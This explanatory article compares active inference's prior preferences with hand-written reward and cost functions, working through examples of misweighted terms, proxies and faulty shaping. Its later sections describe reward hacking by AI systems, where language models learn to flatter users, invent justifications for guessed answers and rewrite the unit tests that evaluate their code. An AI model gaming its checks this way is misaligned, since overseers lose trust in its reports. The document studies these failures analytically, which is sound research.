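# Does a single free-energy objective avoid reward misspecification? Goals as prior preferences in active inference

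## Reward misspecification, active inference and the claim that one removes the other

Active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience, treats perception, learning and action as one process in which an agent minimises a single kind of quantity, free energy, under a model of its world. The agent's goals are represented as prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes that gives higher probability to more wanted outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the more common approach, the agent instead maximises a reward, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes or actions. Control engineers tend to reverse the sign of the reward and call it a cost function, which the agent minimises.

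Some proponents hold that this change removes the need to design a reward, and with it the risk of designing the wrong one. Critics answer that somebody still has to write the preference distribution, which they consider the same work as designing a reward.

### Objectives that miss what the designer wanted

Reward misspecification usually means that a stated objective ranks behaviours differently from how the designer wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*$ for how good a behaviour really is by the developers' standards, and $\hat r$ for the reward they managed to write down. The reward is misspecified whenever $\hat r$ fails to preserve the ordering that $r^*$ gives. Doubling every reward does not cause misspecification, because the ranking stays the same.

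*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. The designer tells the robot to minimise visible clutter, which is easier to measure. The robot may then stuff things into the wrong cabinets and under tables, which scores just as well as tidying. This is reward hacking, behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts a version from 2016 in which a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, so it closes its cameras.

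Misspecification is a fault in the objective, and hacking is an agent's exploitation of that fault. A robot too clumsy to open a cabinet could work under a bad objective for years without exploiting it. Wang and colleagues describe the same thing in training: the written reward and real quality tend to rise together at first, but harder optimisation then pushes the system into unfamiliar cases where they diverge. They treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target.

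In chess, the reward can be written correctly. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) assigns 1 to a won board, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else, which captures all the player wants. Richer domains may have infinitely many states, and nobody can say what each of them is worth. Van Roy compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food and his daughter.

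### What the agent believes

An active inference agent works from a generative model. This is its probability model of how hidden states change, how they produce observations, and which outcomes it prefers. Hidden states are facts the agent cannot read off directly, such as whether the toys are in their box or under the sofa. Observations are what its sensors deliver, here a camera reading that shows either clutter or a clear floor. The predictive part of the generative model, without the preferences, is the world model. A plan is a sequence of actions: drive to the toys, pick them up, drop them in the box. (The literature says "policy" for this. In reinforcement learning that word means a rule from states to actions, as Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, point out.)

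Take perception first. The camera delivers an observation $o$ and the agent needs a belief about the hidden state $s$. Bayes' rule gives the ideal belief, but the sum it requires is often far too long to compute. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a model with 80 parameters that take ten values each: the sum has $10^{80}$ terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. So the agent starts from a manageable belief $q(s)$ and adjusts it to lower the variational free energy:

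$$F[q] \;=\; \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} \;=\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big]\;-\;\ln p(o)$$

Here $q(s)$ is the probability that the agent currently gives to hidden state $s$, and $p(o,s)$ is the joint probability of that state and observation $o$ under the generative model. The ideal Bayesian belief after the observation is $p(s\mid o)$, and $p(o)$ is the overall probability of the observation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another; it is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise of the observation.

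In the right-hand form, the surprise depends only on the model and the observation, so changing $q$ can lower $F$ only by shrinking the divergence, which moves the belief toward the Bayesian posterior. Since the divergence is never negative, $F$ is an upper bound on surprise.

Suppose that, before looking, the robot gives probability 0.5 to the toys being in the box, 0.3 to their being under the sofa and 0.2 to their being on the floor. Its camera always shows a clear floor when the toys are in the box or under the sofa, and never when they are on the floor. If the camera shows a clear floor, the surprise is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.223 nats (a nat is the unit of information when one uses natural logarithms). The belief with the lowest free energy gives 0.625 to the box and 0.375 to the sofa, and its free energy equals the surprise. A fifty-fifty belief has a higher free energy of 0.255 nats.

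This calculation doesn't depend on where anybody wants the toys. Minimising variational free energy over present observations produces accurate beliefs, but an agent with accurate beliefs could still pursue the wrong goal.

### Where the preferences enter

Preferences come in when the agent compares plans. The observations that a plan will bring don't exist yet, so the agent averages over the ones it predicts and gives each plan $\pi$ a score, the expected free energy $G(\pi)$. Lower is better. Sajid and colleagues give the two standard ways of splitting it:

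$$G(\pi) \;=\; -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

$$G(\pi) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\Big[\mathrm{H}\big[p(o\mid s)\big]\Big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

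In both lines, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the distribution in its subscript. The agent's predictions under the plan are $q(o\mid\pi)$ for observations and $q(s\mid\pi)$ for hidden states, while $q(s\mid o,\pi)$ is what it would believe about hidden states after also seeing $o$. The probability of an observation given the hidden state is $p(o\mid s)$, and $\mathrm{H}$ is entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution. The prior preferences are $\tilde p(o)$.

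Pragmatic value is the expected log-probability of the predicted outcomes under the prior preferences. It is high when the plan leads to outcomes the designer marked as probable. Epistemic value is the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the plan's observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. Risk is the divergence from predicted outcomes to preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, as with a camera in a dark room.

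The two splits give the same number if the agent updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference. Information gain equals the total uncertainty about what the agent will observe, minus ambiguity. Substituting this into the upper line combines the total uncertainty with the pragmatic term to form risk. The agent then gives plans with lower $G$ higher probability, in proportion to $\exp(-G)$ in the simplest version.

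Of all these ingredients only $\tilde p(o)$ carries a wish. Everything else is prediction. Someone who swaps in a different $\tilde p(o)$ and leaves the rest alone has the same agent with the same beliefs pursuing a different end. (De Vries attaches the preferences to hidden states instead of observations, so that risk compares predicted states with preferred ones.)

Suppose the designer of the tidying robot puts a preference of 0.9 on a clear reading and 0.1 on a cluttered one. The robot can put the toys in the box, which clears the floor eight times in ten. It can push them under the sofa, which clears the floor nine times in ten. Or it can leave them where they are and cover its camera, which then always gives a clear reading. The hidden state fixes the reading under each plan, so ambiguity is zero and $G$ equals risk.

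| Plan | Chance of a clear reading | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys in the box | 0.8 | −0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| Toys under the sofa | 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Camera covered | 1.0 | −0.105 | 0.000 | 0.105 |

(Figures in nats, rounded.)

The sofa option scores best, and its predicted readings match the designer's distribution exactly. But the designer wanted the toys in the box, and has misspecified the goal through a probability distribution instead of a reward. Covering the camera has the best pragmatic value of the three options, so an agent that maximised only pragmatic value would choose it. Here it comes last because it yields no information. In terms of risk, it overshoots the preferences, because it makes a clear reading certain where they give it a probability of 0.9. Sajid and colleagues draw attention to this difference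 between maximising reward, which means trying to spend all one's time in the most rewarding state, and matching a distribution, which means visiting outcomes in proportion to their preferred probability.

That protection is fragile, though. If the preference for a clear reading rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the scores become 0.429 for the box, 0.144 for the sofa and 0.010 for the covered camera, which now wins by a wide margin. This change slightly more than doubles the preference strength λ, the multiplier that turns costs into log-probabilities. Doubling every reward doesn't change how an agent that only maximises reward ranks its plans, but doubling λ can change an active inference agent's ranking, because that agent weighs its goals against gaining information.

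### The claim in its proponents' terms

Friston, Samothrakis and Montague (2012) gave an early statement of the claim in *Active inference and agency: optimal control without cost functions*. They wrote that reward and cost functions are "absorbed into prior beliefs about state transitions and terminal states", which turns control into a problem of pure inference. Later that year, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) explained the mechanism in *What is value*. The agent holds prior beliefs about the states it will occupy. States that an engineer would call costly are improbable under those beliefs, and therefore surprising, so an agent that acts to keep surprise low avoids them.

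Friston and colleagues use the mountain car, a standard control problem, as their worked example. A car has to park partway up one side of a valley, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gather momentum. They divided position and velocity into 1,024 discrete states and allowed five levels of acceleration. They wrote the goal as a prior belief that the car would end at the parking place with zero velocity. They set no penalty for time spent in the valley and gave every level of acceleration equal prior probability. The detour therefore has to result from inference about which actions would make that final state likely.

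They thought they had mainly gained an explanation. They object that conventional theories explain behaviour by saying it maximises value, then identify value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They argue that prior beliefs at least have an origin we can study, in learning and ultimately in natural selection. This objection concerns theories of organisms, and doesn't by itself imply that an engineer who writes priors will make fewer mistakes than one who writes costs. They also describe their purpose as accommodating optimal control within a larger framework, not offering an alternative implementation of it, and note that different combinations of priors and costs can produce the same decisions.

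Sajid and colleagues argue that reward functions are hard to write and that a poor one can teach an agent the wrong actions. For example, it is unclear whether an agent controlling a thermostat should get positive reward for turning on the heating only in winter. They say active inference "bypasses this problem" by replacing the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes, which an agent can also learn from its own experience. Yet they also grant that one could read a reward function as a log prior preference, or the other way round. If so, their argument seems to depend mostly on the agent learning its preferences, because it is hard to see how a designer who specifies them by hand avoids the problem.

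De Vries, an electrical engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, gives the fullest engineering version of this claim. A table in the paper compares conventional robot architectures with active inference. The row on rewards and preferences contrasts an external reward function with a preference model within the generative model, and lists the advantage as "Avoids a separate reward-design layer". De Vries supports this entry with two criticisms of reinforcement learning. First, designers often have to add extra components to handle uncertainty and exploration, though de Vries acknowledges that several reinforcement-learning methods do represent uncertainty and support exploration. Second, a human still has to design the reward, which is notoriously difficult to do across all the conditions a physical robot will meet. De Vries adds that a standard agent has no principled way to resolve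 its own doubts about whether the reward is correct, because the reward is outside its inference.

De Vries adds that active inference uses the same cost function, variational free energy, for every problem. This function encodes no rewards explicitly and only measures the quality of the agent's beliefs against a learned distribution. One of the distribution's several parts predicts the environment. Another, the preference model, encodes rewarding future states, with parameters that the agent learns from experience.

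The argument from a fixed cost function is weaker than it seems, because "maximise expected cumulative reward" is also a fixed formula, which engineers use unchanged for chess and for warehouse robots. In both frameworks, a person or a learning process supplies the part that changes with the task, whether that is a reward function or a preference model. De Vries's remark about doubt is stronger, because evidence could at least revise preferences inside a probabilistic model. But that evidence would have to be about what the designer wanted, and a camera pointed at the floor doesn't provide it.

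De Vries also acknowledges, in a later discussion of learning, that the paper's argument up to that point "has assumed that the practitioner specifies the generative model", which includes the preference model. De Vries then describes an ideal in which people would state only high-level constraints, such as the desired future states for a cleaning robot's task, and the agent would learn the lower-level structure by itself. This would save labour, but a person would still write the high-level constraints, including "minimise visible clutter".

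### The counterclaim, and three questions inside the dispute

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that specifying the preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They add that designers have to specify it in advance because active inference agents in general cannot learn what they should do.

The two camps partly talk past each other, because "removes reward misspecification" bundles together three questions that could have different answers.

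Whether the objective is single is a mathematical question. De Vries multiplies the predictive model by a preference distribution and by two further priors that favour informative plans. Minimising the variational free energy of the product then yields a score for plans that contains $G$. In this construction, one functional covers both perception and planning, although researchers dispute which formula should serve as expected free energy. But a single functional is compatible with any preferences, including bad ones, so showing that the objective is single does little to answer the other two questions.

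Whether goals still have to be chosen depends on where the prior preferences $\tilde p(o)$ come from. A designer may write them by hand or copy them from an existing reward signal, or the agent may learn them from experience or from people. If every route depends on someone deciding what to prefer or what to learn preferences from, then active inference has moved the risk of specifying the wrong goal without removing it.

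An active inference designer could make as many mistakes as a reward designer and still cause less harm, if seeking information, or matching a distribution instead of maximising outright, kept an agent with the wrong preferences from pursuing them as far. The tidying robot gives some support to both sides: with preferences of 0.9, it rejects covering the camera but still hides the toys. Whether anything similar holds in working robots is an empirical question, and there is little evidence so far. De Vries presents no benchmark comparisons with existing methods and calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated".

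## Writing a cost function by hand and how it goes wrong

When proponents say that active inference avoids reward design, they are usually comparing it with an engineer who writes a cost function by hand. Most such functions are weighted sums. The engineer lists what matters, finds a way to measure each item, and adds up the measurements with a weight on each:

$$C = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n$$

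Each $c_i$ is a measured quantity, such as minutes or collisions, and $w_i$ is the price of one unit of it.

### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside an office building. The fast route takes 1 minute and carries a 10% chance of bumping someone. The slow route takes 3 minutes and carries a 1% chance. The designer sets the cost of a delivery at minutes plus $w$ times bumps, so the expected costs are

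$$C_{\text{fast}} = 1 + 0.10\,w \qquad\qquad C_{\text{slow}} = 3 + 0.01\,w$$

The weight $w$ is the number of minutes of delay that are as bad as one bump. The designer wants the robot to take the slow route and picks $w = 10$, which seems cautious next to a one-minute trip. With this weight, the fast route has a cost of 2.0 and the slow route 3.1, so the robot takes the fast one. The slow route takes 2 minutes longer and prevents 0.09 bumps per trip, so the robot chooses it only if $w$ is greater than 2/0.09, or about 22.2 minutes per bump.

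| Weight on a bump (minutes) | Fast route | Slow route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.1 | fast |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.2 | fast |
| 22.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | either |
| 30 | 4.0 | 3.3 | slow |

### How engineers arrive at the numbers

Even listing the terms of a cost function is hard for a system that operates among people. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress toward the destination, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and various effects on people outside it. These are measured in different units. Breaking a traffic law might lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another.

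The engineer therefore has to scale the terms before the weights mean anything. If the delivery robot's clock reports seconds instead of minutes, the robot takes the slow route only when the weight on a bump exceeds 1,333. A weight of 30, which worked in minutes, now sends it back to the fast route. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as a common unit. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, puts a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 it valued one statistical life at $11.6 million. Somebody would still have to put a dollar value on frightening a passenger, but other people could see the figure and dispute it.

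Many engineers also add shaping terms, which are extra rewards for steps toward the goal, because an agent learns slowly if the only feedback comes at the end of a long trip. (Most of the research here concerns rewards rather than costs.)

Then they run the system, watch what it does, change the weights and run it again. Knox and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published driving rewards, and all eight teams that described their design process had used some version of this trial and error. Knox and colleagues object that the result may suit only the algorithm and the conditions in which somebody tuned it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found evidence of such overfitting when they watched experts design rewards. The experts also tended to judge each action in each state separately, although the algorithms optimise the total reward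 over time. A similar mistake could produce the delivery robot's $w = 10$, because a penalty of 10 looks large beside a 1-minute trip even though the robot incurs it only one time in ten on the fast route.

Conditions that look easy can still expose a fault. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a self-driving car that crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a setting that had scored as easy on a measure of difficulty.

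Researchers have since automated much of this loop with language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains agents on it and revises the code based on the results. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed a preliminary check, but the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Most of these rewards are weighted sums. Automation has made the weights easier to tune, but later rounds seem mainly to adjust them and rarely make large changes to the structure of the sum.

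A hand-written cost function can go wrong because a term has the wrong weight, a term is missing, a proxy replaces the real quantity, or shaping changes which behaviour is best. Each error affects the agent's behaviour differently.

### A wrong weight

With $w = 10$, the delivery robot arrives in a minute and never gets stuck, but it bumps someone on about one trip in ten. This is how an agent with a wrong weight usually behaves. It takes account of everything on the designer's list but trades one item for another at a rate the designer would reject.

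Tuning $w$ by watching the robot can be frustrating. Doubling $w$ from 10 to 20 doesn't change the robot's route, so the designer gets no sign that the weight is nearer to the right value. The route changes abruptly once $w$ is somewhere past 22.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested how well people choose reward weights. They asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to choose weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. They supplied the reward's eight terms, which they assumed were sufficient. Participants watched 15 pairs of recorded flights and saw which one in each pair an expert preferred.

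Five participants could also see the total reward their weights gave to each flight. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a single score, from −1 to 1, for how closely the ranking implied by their weights agreed with the expert's. They made about 44 adjustments, and their agents landed 63% of the time.

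The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), though the groups were tiny. The standard error in the group without the score was 20 percentage points, the largest possible for five people with that average, so one person's agents must have landed nearly every time and the other four people's almost never. Four of the five trained practitioners therefore failed, even though somebody else had already chosen the terms.

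Knox and colleagues had earlier found badly wrong weights in published work. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. For nine of those ten they could estimate the score of two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. (One of the seven came from a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply.)

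The reward published with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, shows how this can happen. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress. Going by the units that Knox and colleagues report, the worst possible collision damage subtracts only 0.00002 points, which the car earns back in a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash also ends the trip, so the car loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, but it can still score higher than a parked car, which earns nothing.

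For the two functions that did prefer parking, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before the function would rather leave it parked. They illustrate the method with made-up scores of −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for arriving. The function is indifferent between parking and driving when the probability $p$ of arriving satisfies

$$-5 = 10\,p - 10\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 0.25$, or three crashes for every successful trip. None of the nine real functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

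Researchers set such low penalties because an agent that has just begun to learn crashes often, and under a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty could start low and rise to its true value as the agent improves. This would keep the goal separate from the help the agent gets in learning it.

### A missing term

Leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and tuning the other weights won't reliably fix the omission. The delivery robot's cost counts bumps but ignores their force, so brushing a sleeve and knocking somebody over receive the same penalty. Even with $w = 30$, the robot would accept a much harder collision to save one second. When a term is missing, the agent typically neglects something any person would have noticed, even though it is careful about everything in the sum. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car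 that earns reward for progress but has no term for the passengers' experience, and so may accelerate and brake violently.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a more alarming case, in which a robot had to scratch a patient's itch in a simulated care task. An agent trained on a machine-written reward scored well on the task's own reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It also did badly on the benchmark's separate score for the patient's preferences. This suggests that the reference reward either left out force or counted it far too little.

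### A proxy in place of the real quantity

The delivery robot counts signals from a contact sensor, and the designer hopes that this count matches the actual number of bumps. Suppose the designer has raised $w$ to 30, so that the slow route should have the lower cost, 3.3 against 4.0, but the sensor misses half of all bumps. The measured cost is then 2.5 for the fast route and 3.15 for the slow one, so the robot goes back to the fast route. Raising $w$ above 44.4 would make it choose the slow route again.

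Changing $w$ wouldn't help if the robot learned to turn as it passed people, so that they touched its side, where it has no sensor. The recorded bumps would fall to zero, and the fast route would cost 1 and the slow route at least 3, whatever the value of $w$. People in the corridor would still complain about being bumped. When a proxy is bad, the measured score usually improves while the real quantity stays the same or gets worse, so somebody has to measure the real quantity in another way to notice the problem.

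Even a sensible-looking measure can rank behaviours wrongly. Knox and colleagues consider scoring a taxi by the fraction of the route it completes. One taxi always stops halfway. Another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both have an expected score of one half, but most passengers would much prefer a cancelled ride to being left halfway.

The 2026 benchmark also tested walking and crawling by a simulated humanoid. Of 67 trained agents, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. Unnatural movement can still complete the task, and it could have come from reinforcement learning rather than the reward. To check, the researchers wrote two movement scripts by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backward and one that made it rock in place. Both earned a comparable reward. The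 fault was therefore in the reward, which did not distinguish these movements from what its designers presumably meant by walking and crawling.

### Shaping that changes the best behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot's designer wants it to learn faster and takes 0.5 off the cost every time it reaches a corridor marker nearer to the destination, with no extra penalty for moving away. If the markers are 0.1 minutes apart, going back one marker and forward again adds 0.2 to the cost for time and takes off 0.5, so each round trip lowers the total by 0.3. The robot does best by repeating this trip forever and never delivering the parcel. Agents with faulty shaping tend to repeat or linger at a step that was meant to lead to the goal.

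*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes an early example of a reward going wrong from Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 work on teaching a simulated agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states nearer to success. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

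$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent gains the rise in potential when it moves forward, but loses that gain if it returns.

The proof is short. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best total reward that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that this total equals the immediate reward $R$ plus the discounted best total from the next state:

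$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Now subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the average:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + F + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, whose reward is $R + F$, and $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ solves it. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of shaping can change the best behaviour, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

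With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards on a delivery add up to the potential at the destination minus the potential at the start. That total is the same for both routes, so the gap between 2.0 and 3.1 doesn't change. Potential-based shaping preserves the cost function's ranking even when that ranking is wrong, so it can't correct a bad weight such as $w = 10$.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, which matters when engineers choose the scales by trial and error.

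Engineers often shape rewards without any such guarantee. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping, for example by penalising lane changes or distance from the centre of the lane. A penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. They examined eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best behaviour.

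Van Roy gives a small example of how much harm this can do. An agent waits in a common state, where its reward is 0, until it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can move to a goal with a reward of $M$ before starting again. If the wait averages 100 steps and $M$ is 50, going round the cycle gives an average reward of (50 − 1)/102, or about 0.48 per step.

A designer who knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal might replace its cost of 1 with a reward of $M/20$, here 2.5. An agent that stays in the intermediate state then collects 2.5 per step, while one that keeps going round collects about 0.51, so the agent stays there for good. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible, even though the designer valued the intermediate state at only a twentieth of the goal. A potential-based bonus would add no reward for staying there, because the potential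 doesn't change.

The same thing can happen when nobody writes the bonus deliberately. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in this three-state setting, an algorithm that learns rewards from people's choices can arrive at the same worst case if people favour states for what they lead to. Van Roy describes a real case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a reward learned from human choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there. Staged goals in active inference may have a similar problem, because the designer gives intermediate outcomes some preference of their own.

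### More capable agents

A delivery robot with a faulty cost function would do no harm if its map lacked the fast route, just as the tidying robot did no harm when it was too clumsy to open a cabinet. The delivery robot would take the slow route even with $w = 10$, and adding the fast route to its map would make its behaviour worse.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt were early to study this systematically, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on these rewards and scored the agents on the true reward as well. Depending on the task, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

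In the traffic task, cars under the agent's control had to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true goal included a short average journey time, and one of the faulty rewards replaced this with high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

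Another reward, used in the pandemic task, had no term for political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions early, before the public saw much sign of infection. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low but would probably have been very unpopular.

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the fall was sudden. Only one of the four rewards with wrong weights caused a fall, compared with three of the four that measured a goal by the wrong quantities and the only one that measured speed over too small a stretch of road. Nine rewards that the researchers built themselves can't establish a general pattern, and one of the apparently harmless weights, in *Riverraid*, led to worse play when they trained the agent for longer. Still, the result for wrong weights fits the delivery robot example, where a wrong weight has no effect until it crosses a threshold.

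Misspecified rewards don't always lead to hacking. Pan and colleagues rewarded some *Riverraid* agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was to score points. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. But hacking occurred in other cases where the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated, so correlation gives little assurance that agents won't hack a reward.

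These networks were small by current standards, and language models now write rewards too. In the 2026 benchmark, the two strongest methods scored higher than the earlier ones, but no method consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on the humanoid and care tasks. The scores were also a poor guide to success on those tasks. Their correlation with human ratings of task completion was 0.36 for the care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid, compared with 0.78 for simple arm movements. The researchers suspect that stronger automated design will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback, but the evidence for this is thin because there were only two raters.

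Large language models can also exploit a reward. Their developers rarely write the reward as a weighted sum. They may train a second network to predict which of two answers people prefer, ask another AI system to judge, or run an automatic check such as a unit test. The survey by Wang and colleagues collects recent cases of exploitation from all of these methods, and most fit the kinds of failure described above.

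Models trained on human preferences learn to write long, heavily formatted answers and to agree with the user, because these proxies for quality were correlated with approval in the training data. An automatic check on a mathematics answer usually covers only the final result, so the reward has no term for sound reasoning, and a model can guess the answer and invent a justification. Agents that write software sometimes rewrite the tests used to evaluate their work, much as the delivery robot might turn its unsensed side toward people.

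Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that hacking is a natural consequence of reducing complex human aims to a simple score and then optimising hard against it. They also cite evidence that models which learn harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive more generally. Their account would explain why larger models hack more, but Pan and colleagues' *Riverraid* agents show that a simplified score can sometimes be good enough.

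Developers commonly limit the damage by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the usual formula, training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new model's answers and those of a reference model. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference, where the learned reward is more likely to be accurate, but it also limits real improvement. $\beta$ is another weight in the objective that the developers have to choose.

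## Turning a cost function into prior preferences

An engineer who already has a cost function can convert it into prior preferences with one formula. If $C(o)$ is the cost of outcome $o$, then

$$\tilde p(o) \;=\; \frac{e^{-\lambda C(o)}}{Z}, \qquad Z \;=\; \sum_{o'} e^{-\lambda C(o')}$$

The exponential gives lower-cost outcomes larger numbers. Dividing by $Z$, the sum of these numbers over all possible outcomes, makes them add up to 1. The preference strength λ sets how many nats of log-probability an outcome loses per unit of cost.

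The delivery robot has four possible outcomes, because a trip takes 1 or 3 minutes and either includes a bump or doesn't. With the designer's mistaken weight of $w = 10$, and with λ = 1, $Z$ is about 0.418 and the preferences come out like this:

| Outcome | Cost | Preferred probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, no bump | 1 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 1 minute, bump | 11 | 0.00004 | −10.127 |
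| 3 minutes, no bump | 3 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| 3 minutes, bump | 13 | 0.000005 | −12.127 |

### Terms, weights and the constant

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each term of the cost function becomes a separate factor in the preferences:

$$e^{-\lambda(w_1c_1+\dots+w_nc_n)} \;=\; e^{-\lambda w_1c_1}\times\dots\times e^{-\lambda w_nc_n}$$

The robot has one factor for time and one for bumps, each scaled to add up to 1. The time factor gives 0.8808 to a 1-minute trip and 0.1192 to a 3-minute trip, and the bump factor gives 0.99995 to no bump and 0.00005 to a bump. Multiplying 0.8808 by 0.99995 gives the 0.881 in the first row of the table. Multiplying the factors treats time and bumps as independent, so if the designer thinks a bump is worse when the robot is already late, the product leaves that out, just as the sum did.

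A weight becomes a difference between log-probabilities. For any two outcomes,

$$\ln\tilde p(o_1)-\ln\tilde p(o_2) \;=\; \lambda\,\big[C(o_2)-C(o_1)\big]$$

A bump therefore lowers the log-probability by $\lambda w$, here 10 nats, and an extra minute lowers it by $\lambda$, here 1 nat. The prior still encodes the designer's judgement that one bump is as bad as ten minutes of delay, now expressed in nats.

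The constant $Z$ drops out when the agent compares plans. For a plan's pragmatic value, the conversion gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln\tilde p(o)\big] \;=\; -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[C(o)\big]\;-\;\ln Z$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the plan, so pragmatic value ranks plans exactly as expected cost does, whatever λ is. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) derives the same identity for whole histories of states and actions and describes it as the foundation for active inference.

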